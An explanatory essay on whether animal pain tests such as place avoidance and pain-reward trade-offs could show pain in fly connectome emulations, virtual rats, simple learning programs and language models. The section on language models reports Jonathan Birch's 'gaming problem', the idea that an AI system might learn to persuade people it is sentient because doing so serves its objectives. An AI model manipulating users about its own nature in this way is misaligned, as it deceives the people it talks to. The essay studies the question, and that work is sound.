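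Licking 508 times does not show that the water was worth more to the mouse, because the light might trigger licking directly. A better test would be whether a stimulated mouse accepts more puffs for the same drop, and whether its indifference point rises with the strength of the stimulation, as it should with real thirst. Flies have passed a simple version of this test. When Bodas and colleagues activated hunger-signalling neurons in fed flies, more flies crossed the shock zone, but only if they could smell food.

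A simulated need would also have to fall as the animal satisfies it. Real thirst fades as a mouse drinks, but a light that stays on would keep the mouse drinking long after its body had enough water, so the computer would have to dim the light a little with each drop. It could then leave out the water and dim the light as a reward when the mouse reaches a place on the virtual track.

Mice should be able to learn to dim the light that stimulates these thirst neurons, since animals will work to turn off this stimulation, and Gordon-Fennell's head-fixed mice learned to turn a wheel to pause other unpleasant stimulation. But the reward would be relief from something unpleasant, as with the dark chamber in the conflict-avoidance test. Whether a mouse accepted shocks to dim the light would therefore depend on how much it minded the artificial thirst as well as how much it minded the shocks. An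 artificial learner has no blood that can become too concentrated, so a programmer would have to write in both the need and whatever relieves it.

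## Pain tests when the animal is simulated as well

If the animal is simulated too, the programmer has to supply the system that learns and weighs options. One way is whole brain emulation, which Anders Sandberg, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, defined as copying the functional structure of biological nervous systems into software (quoted in Cision's *Can software suffer?*, 2014). Another is to train an artificial neural network until it moves a simulated body the way a real animal does. An emulated mouse that avoided a room where it had been punished might do so for the same reasons as a live mouse, but a trained network would most likely do so because of its training.

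### Simulated flies and rats

Fruit flies come closest to emulation because researchers have a map, called a connectome, of the neurons and synapses in the adult's whole brain and nerve cord. Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) describes a well-publicised attempt to link a connectome-based brain model, with about 140,000 neurons, to a simulated body. Virtual taste cues guide the fly to food, virtual dust makes it stop and groom, and then it eats. But the company chose by hand which of the brain's output neurons would steer the body, and controllers trained to imitate real flies produce the walking. An approaching dark shape activates escape neurons in the brain model, but the body cannot yet escape. Learning and internal states such as hunger are largely missing, so this fly could take neither pain test, because one requires remembering a punished place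 and the other requires weighing hunger against a punisher.

Other simulated flies depend more on training. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (2025) describes one by Vaxenburg and colleagues, in which an artificial neural network learned to reproduce the recorded walking and flight of real flies. The simulated fly can follow a winding trench without hitting the sides, but it does so using the trained network, not modelled fly neurons. *Whole-Brain Connectomic Graph Model Enables Whole-Body Locomotion Control in Fruit Fly* (2026) describes a controller laid out like the fly connectome, which still had to learn to move the body.

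Simulated rats have realistic bodies but no copied brain. *A virtual rodent predicts the structure of neural activity across behaviours* (Aldarondo, Merel and colleagues, 2024) used an artificial neural network to control a model of a rat's body in a physics simulator. The Harvard Gazette (2024) reports that the network was trained on recorded movements of real rats, and that its activity predicted activity in the brains of real rats during the same behaviours. *Author Correction* (Aldarondo, Merel and colleagues, 2025) fixed a software bug that had wrongly excluded many neurons. The fix increased the number analysed from 1,249 to 2,654 in the striatum and from 843 to 1,177 in the motor cortex, and the conclusions did not change. A network can evidently resemble a brain in how it controls movement without being a copy of one. The result is not evidence about pain, and if this virtual rat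 avoided a place, it would do so because of its training.

The virtual rat in *A computational model of learning flexible navigation in a maze* is better suited to a place test. It learns mazes using a model of how place cells replay past routes, and the experiments include changed goals, detours and shortcuts. A programmer could easily add a punished arm to the maze, but the punisher would be a number the programmer chose.

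Neither test can be run on a simulated mouse cortex alone. The cortex includes the anterior cingulate, but signals from a sore paw reach that region through the spinal cord and other structures outside the cortex. A simulated cortex also has no body, so it cannot walk away.

### Reflexes from the wiring alone

Muñoz Arias (2026, *The cyborg fly*) simulated two fly connectomes, one from a female and one from a male, to see what a connectome does without training. Each ran as a network of about 160,000 neurons in a simulated body. Each model neuron adds up its inputs, which leak away over a few hundredths of a second, and fires when the total crosses a threshold. The number of synapses sets the strength of each connection.

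Some simple reactions came from the wiring. When the experimenter pushed a leg joint, neurons in both networks resisted the push. An expanding disc activated the male network's escape neurons strongly enough for an added detector to signal take-off in 16 of 16 runs in each of 12 conditions. When something touched one antenna, the male fly backed up in 27 of 32 runs. The female network showed neither of these last two reactions, partly because its visual system is incomplete in the data. Neither connectome produced coordinated walking on six legs, so Muñoz Arias added an engineered walking controller that took its commands from the network.

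These reactions resemble paw withdrawal. Modelled neurons produce them, but a reflex is weak evidence of pain even in a living rat, and the simulated flies did not need to remember an unpleasant event to react this way.

### A simulated fly that learns to avoid an odour

Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues (2026), in *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome*, added learning. They built a network of 172,433 neurons from the female connectome and kept the settings of an earlier published brain model. They connected the network to a simulated body with two hand-written rules, one that turned odours and looming objects into activity in sensory neurons and another that turned the network's output into walking and steering.

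The learning took place in the mushroom body, which flies use to learn about odours. Its Kenyon cells respond to odours and pass signals to output neurons, some of which promote approach and others avoidance. Minnick and colleagues reduced this output to a number they call the valence:

valence = (approach spikes − avoidance spikes) / 37.35

The constant only sets the scale. When the valence is positive, the steering rule shortens the steps on the side where the odour is stronger, so the fly turns towards the odour. When the valence is negative, it shortens the steps on the other side, so the fly turns away.

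Before training, the approach neurons fired about 103 spikes in each 50-millisecond step and the avoidance neurons about 50, which gives a valence of about 1.4. Minnick and colleagues then ran six training episodes of six seconds each. While the fly walked in the odour, they switched on a reinforcement signal that weakened the synapses from active Kenyon cells to some of the output neurons. Approach firing fell to 37 spikes, avoidance firing stayed at about 49, and the valence dropped to about −0.3. All 20 simulated flies reached the odour source before training, and none did afterwards. The trained flies' closest distance to the source was typically 19.6 mm, compared with 0.15 mm for flies whose synapses could not change.

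The network had not learned about the odour, although its behaviour looks like conditioned avoidance with an odour in place of a room. A control group that received the reinforcement without the odour avoided the source just as much. About two-thirds of the network's Kenyon cells fired whether or not an odour was present, whereas in live flies only 5–10% respond to a given odour, so the reinforcement signal weakened the same synapses either way.

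The researchers traced the excess firing to one class of neurons in the antennal lobe, the first relay for smell, and reduced its output to 15%. In the adjusted network, none of the 20 flies trained with the odour reached the source, while all 20 given only the reinforcement did. Without the reinforcement-only group, an experimenter would have counted the first version of the fly as a success too.

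### How much of the avoidance came from the neurons

Muñoz Arias rebuilt the navigation part of the experiment to find out what the connectome contributed. The rebuilt fly reached an average of 22.8 of 32 odour sources, against 30.25 in the original, and so missed the standard Muñoz Arias had set in advance. But as in the original, the fly did worse when its network was altered. It reached 6.2 sources with shuffled connections and 2.7 without its mushroom body. On those results alone, navigation seems to depend on the real wiring.

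Muñoz Arias then switched off the hand-written odour rule. The intact network still produced its full valence, but the fly reached only 1.9 sources, the same as a random walk. With the valence fixed at +1 instead, the fly reached 23.5 sources with the intact network, 22.9 with the shuffled one and 24.8 with the damaged one, so the network had affected the result only through the valence it supplied.

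Minnick and colleagues partly anticipated this. They say that their experiments test what the connectome supplies to the steering rule, and do not show that the connectome computes the turn. They also point out that the valence passes through four layers of measured connections and falls from 1.41 to 0.11 when the connections are shuffled. So the neurons determine whether this fly approaches or avoids an odour, but the programmer wrote the rule that carries out the choice.

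The learned avoidance depends on the same rule, so it is best described as a change in one number, produced by modelled synapses under an imposed signal. This is more than any of the other simulated animals here offers, but much less than an emulated fly avoiding something because its own neurons detected damage.

### The case for testing an emulation like a live animal

A better emulation might not need such rules, and there is an argument for giving it the same tests as a live mouse. A brain learns about an injury only through signals along nerve fibres. Live mice avoided a chamber where light had activated their pain fibres without injuring them, so these signals can cause avoidance without the usual stimulus, such as a hot surface. Suppose an emulation received the same signals and reproduced everything from the incoming fibres to the outgoing commands to the muscles. It would then process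 the signals and move as the mouse does. If the mouse's avoidance is evidence of pain, the emulation's should be too, unless someone can name a difference between them that matters to pain.

One difference that might matter is that the emulation is software. Philosophers disagree about whether it does, and a behavioural test cannot settle the dispute, because the emulation is assumed to behave just as the live animal does. Sandberg (2014), in *Ethics of brain emulations*, calls the moral status of animal emulations uncertain and proposes a "principle of analogy" for judging how people treat virtual animals. Live Science's *Uploading the Mind* quotes Sandberg's remark in the paper that if pinching a live mouse's tail is cruel, "the same cruel impulse is present" in pinching an emulated one's. That remark is about the person who pinches, and it would hold even if the emulation felt nothing.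 The argument for transfer also depends on the claim that the emulated mouse itself may be hurt.

Hormones and some of the signals for thirst reach the brain through the blood, so the premise that it receives only nerve signals is also not quite true. In principle this is easy to fix by simulating the blood as well. But the emulation then has to include more and more of the body, and nobody has a list of everything that pain depends on.

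Current models built from wiring diagrams can lack connections that an animal uses to escape a threat. Minnick and colleagues tested 15 pathways in their network whose function in live flies is already known, using criteria set in advance. Seven passed in full. The neuron that triggers a fly's fast escape did not activate the motor neuron for the jump, because in the animal the two share an electrical connection that is missing from the connectome. After the researchers added the connection by hand, the motor neuron responded. In a pain test on the original network, the simulated fly would have detected a threat but failed to jump, and the tester would have had to guess whether the fault lay in the simulation or the fly.

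So the argument is sound for an emulation that is faithful in every respect that matters to pain, but it does not establish whether a particular emulation is that faithful. The test result cannot establish this either, because an unfaithful emulation can avoid a room just as well.

### Who decides what counts as punishment

A programmer can make a simulated animal avoid anything. If the programmer assigns a reward of −1 to a striped room, a learning program will come to avoid that room, and the same works for a water spout. Because the programmer chose the penalty, the avoidance doesn't show what the program dislikes.

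Minnick's fly illustrates the problem, because the same wiring produced avoidance, indifference or approach depending on where the reinforcement signal acted and how valence was calculated. In the main version, the signal acted only on the parts of the mushroom body that real flies use for aversive learning, and the valence was the difference between approach and avoidance firing. The trained flies avoided the source. When the signal acted on every part, they walked past the source without turning towards or away from it. When the valence was instead the total firing of all the output neurons, which cannot be negative, all 20 trained flies still reached the source.

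A defender of the test can reply that the main version was the least arbitrary of these. The researchers took both choices from experiments on live flies rather than picking whatever made the fly turn away. An experimenter also always chooses the punisher. Daou and colleagues chose which of their mice's fibres would respond to light, and Krishnan and colleagues chose where to put the shocks. But they chose only the input, and whether a mouse minded it depended on the mouse. Activating the Mrgprd fibres of Wang's mice, for example, did not make them avoid the chamber.

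This suggests that the designer of an emulation may choose which emulated nerve fibres to activate, but should not write rules for what the emulation does as a result or signal directly to its synapses that something bad has happened. Minnick's fly fails this standard because the reinforcement signal came from the researchers, not from the fly's own senses. The researchers name a signal from the network's own dopamine neurons as a possible next step.

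### A learner with one stored number

Avoidance and trade-offs can also come from something far too simple for most people to credit with pain. Take a program that chooses repeatedly between two rooms. One is empty, and the program stores a value of 0 for it. The other gives a punishment of −1, and the program updates its value V after every visit:

V(new) = V(old) + 0.5 × (outcome − V(old))

The 0.5 is the learning rate, meaning that each visit moves the value halfway to what has just happened. Starting from 0, three visits take it to −0.5, −0.75 and −0.875. The program then chooses the punished room with probability

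P = 1 / (1 + e^(−2V))

This is the same kind of choice rule as in the thirsty mouse example, except that the 2 (the "inverse temperature") makes the choices more sensitive to value. With V at −0.875, the program enters the punished room 15% of the time, down from 50% before it had learned anything. This is conditioned place avoidance, and it persists on the next choice even if the punishment is off, because the program chooses by its stored value.

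The programmer could put a reward in the punished room as well and train a fresh copy of the program for three visits in each case.

| Reward | Outcome of each visit | Stored value after three visits | Chooses punished room |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 | −0.875 | 15% |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.4375 | 29% |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 50% |
| 1.5 | +0.5 | +0.4375 | 71% |

The program accepts the same punishment more often for a larger reward and is indifferent when the reward is exactly 1, so it passes the trade-off test too. It would probably also pass the yoked control, because a partner that received the same punishments regardless of which room it was in would tend to end up with similar values for both rooms. The program does all this with one stored number and two lines of arithmetic.

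A system may appear to trade off a nuisance against a goal without even the stored number. In the male fly that Muñoz Arias simulated, the effect of a touch on the antenna depended on how strongly the experimenter drove the fly to walk. With no walking drive it backed up, with a moderate drive it nearly stopped, and with the full drive it barely slowed, from 14.5 mm a second to between 13.5 and 13.9. Nothing in the simulation had learned that the touch was bad or that walking was worthwhile, though an observer who saw only the fly could describe it as accepting a nuisance in order to get somewhere.

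A defender of the tests can reply that nobody relies on them alone. Researchers take a mouse's avoidance seriously because mice also have nociceptors, a cingulate cortex, a response to painkillers and a common ancestor with people, who can say that they hurt. The behaviour adds evidence about an animal that could already plausibly feel pain. I think this reply succeeds for mice, but it implies that the tests provide much weaker evidence about anything that lacks those other features, and an emulation has them only to the extent that it is faithful.

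### Language models and the gaming problem

Testing language models for pain raises what Jonathan Birch, a philosopher at the London School of Economics, calls the gaming problem, which does not arise with mice. In Built In's *Testing for Sentience in AI*, he says that a system might show every marker of sentience because it is sentient, or because it has learned to persuade people that it is. In an essay with the philosopher Kristin Andrews, excerpted by LSE (2023), he adds that persuading users of its sentience could serve many of an AI system's possible objectives, even if the system felt nothing.

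In IEEE Spectrum's *Worry About Sentient AI—Not for the Reasons You Think*, Birch contrasts testing language models for sentience with animal research. Researchers don't have to ask whether a mouse has studied what people find convincing, while a language model's training data may contain everything it needs to convince people that it is sentient. Birch would look for markers of sentience deeper in the computation than behaviour, but says he does not have the solution.

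Keeling, Street and colleagues (2024) applied the trade-off test to language models in *Can LLMs make trade-offs involving stipulated pain and pleasure states?* The models had to choose between scoring the most points and either avoiding a pain or gaining a pleasure, which the researchers described in words and set at different intensities. According to Scientific American's *Could Pain Help Test AI for Sentience?*, the researchers took the idea from the shock experiments with hermit crabs. They wanted to avoid asking models how they felt, because a model's answer may only repeat what people have written.

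Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Command R+, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini each made at least one clear trade-off, in which most responses stopped maximising points once the stated pain or pleasure passed a threshold. Llama 3.1 405B showed some graded sensitivity to both. At every intensity, Gemini 1.5 Pro and PaLM 2 avoided pain and usually preferred points to pleasure, so they made no trade-off. A rule as simple as "never choose pain" would produce the same responses to the penalties.

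Testing choices instead of reports does not remove the gaming problem, because the training text also contains many descriptions of people who accept mild pain for a gain but refuse severe pain. A model that continued such text well would show the same threshold. The punisher is also weaker than any in the rodent work. Light on a mouse's pain fibres changes what its nervous system receives, whereas here the pain is only a word with a stated intensity. Birch, a co-author of the study, told Scientific American that there is no comprehensive test for sentience in AI.

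This objection would mostly not apply to an emulated mouse, since nothing in a mouse's wiring comes from human writing, but it would partly apply to a simulated rat with a trained controller. If the training recordings included rats with a sore paw, the simulated rat would learn to limp and keep off that paw, although it had no nociceptors. It would not be trying to persuade anyone, but its behaviour would be just as poor a guide to whether it felt pain.

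The same worry applies to fly models with trained parts. Muñoz Arias cites a study nicknamed the "digital sphinx", in which a worm's connectome steered a fly's body through a trained decoder. Brunton, whose team built the model, told The Transmitter, a neuroscience news site, that this kind of training can capture fly behaviour "really well" even when the model is not biologically realistic.

### Checks that would separate an emulation from a simple learner

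The two-room program passes both pain tests but is unlike an animal in almost every other way. An observer can therefore tell it from a live mouse by looking for things that only the mouse does.

Mice make characteristic errors. In Bloem's head-fixed mice, for example, past rewards influenced choices for longer than past air puffs did. The two-room program cannot show this asymmetry, because it combines reward and punishment into one number and the influence of both fades at the same rate. An emulated mouse should show it without being programmed to. Rats whose place cells fire by distance run might hesitate at the wrong end of a virtual track, and an emulation of such a rat should make the same mistake.

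Minnick's network has already passed a small check of this kind outside the body. After training on one odour, the network also responded less to a second one, and the effect grew with the similarity between them. At the lower of two training strengths, the drop in output for an odour that shared no receptor types with the trained one was 13% as large as the drop for the trained odour. For an odour that shared four out of five, it was 96% as large. Live flies also generalise more between odours with similar codes. The model's learning rule acts on one synapse at a time and doesn't specify this pattern.

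Another check is extinction, the fading of a learned response once the punishment stops. In the two-room program, each unpunished visit halves the stored value, so the chance of choosing the formerly punished room rises from 15% to 29%, 39% and then 45% over three visits. The program needs almost seven choices on average to make the first of those visits. Fear in Krishnan's mice faded less regularly, and in one version of the experiment it rose again on the third day. Minnick's fly would do worse than the program because its learning rule can only weaken synapses. As described, the fly would avoid the odour for good.

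Damaging or silencing part of the brain should have the same effects in the emulation as in the animal. An emulated rat with cingulate damage should stop avoiding a place paired with formalin but still lift its paw, as live rats with that damage do. It should also keep avoiding a place where it received shocks, as Gao's rats did. If an experimenter silenced the pathway from the nucleus reuniens to the hippocampus in an emulated mouse, the mouse should freeze more in both the shocked corridor and the safe one, as Ratigan's mice did.

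The two-room program can't be damaged selectively, because deleting its stored number deletes all it has learned. Minnick's simulated fly can. Removing its mushroom body abolished its approach to odours in all 20 runs but left its walking and wall avoidance intact, while removing the same number of neurons at random left approach mostly intact. But both Minnick and colleagues and Muñoz Arias found that a fixed valence restored navigation in a fly with this damage, so the lesion removed one input to a hand-written rule. Lesion results are convincing only when no such rule connects the damaged part to the behaviour.

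The most direct test for punishment is whether an emulated mouse learns to avoid a place without being programmed to. An experimenter could activate the mouse's TRPV1 fibres while it was in one of two rooms, with no reward signal, punishment signal or steering rule, and see whether it later avoided that room. Activating the Mrgprd fibres in the same way should make it lift its paw but not avoid the room. After an emulated injury to the leg nerve, activating the Mrgprd fibres should cause avoidance too, as it did in Wang's mice. A designer who had only labelled some inputs as bad would have to know all three results in advance to fake them.

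A programmer who knows the published results could add a second stored number for punishment, another for recovery, and a rule for each lesion until the program matches everything on the list. The checks are therefore much stronger evidence if the emulation's settings are fixed before the comparison and the live results are either collected afterwards or taken from experiments that weren't used to build it. Minnick and colleagues partly did this by keeping the published settings and writing down their predictions before nearly every run, although they had to scale one class of synapse before the learning worked.

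These checks raise an ethical problem that the two-room program does not. To confirm that an emulated mouse reacts to a nerve injury as a live one does, an experimenter has to give it the emulated injury. An emulation accurate enough to pass may also be able to suffer. Sandberg's principle of analogy would apply before the experimenter knew the result, so the experimenter would have to justify the injury as if the mouse were alive.
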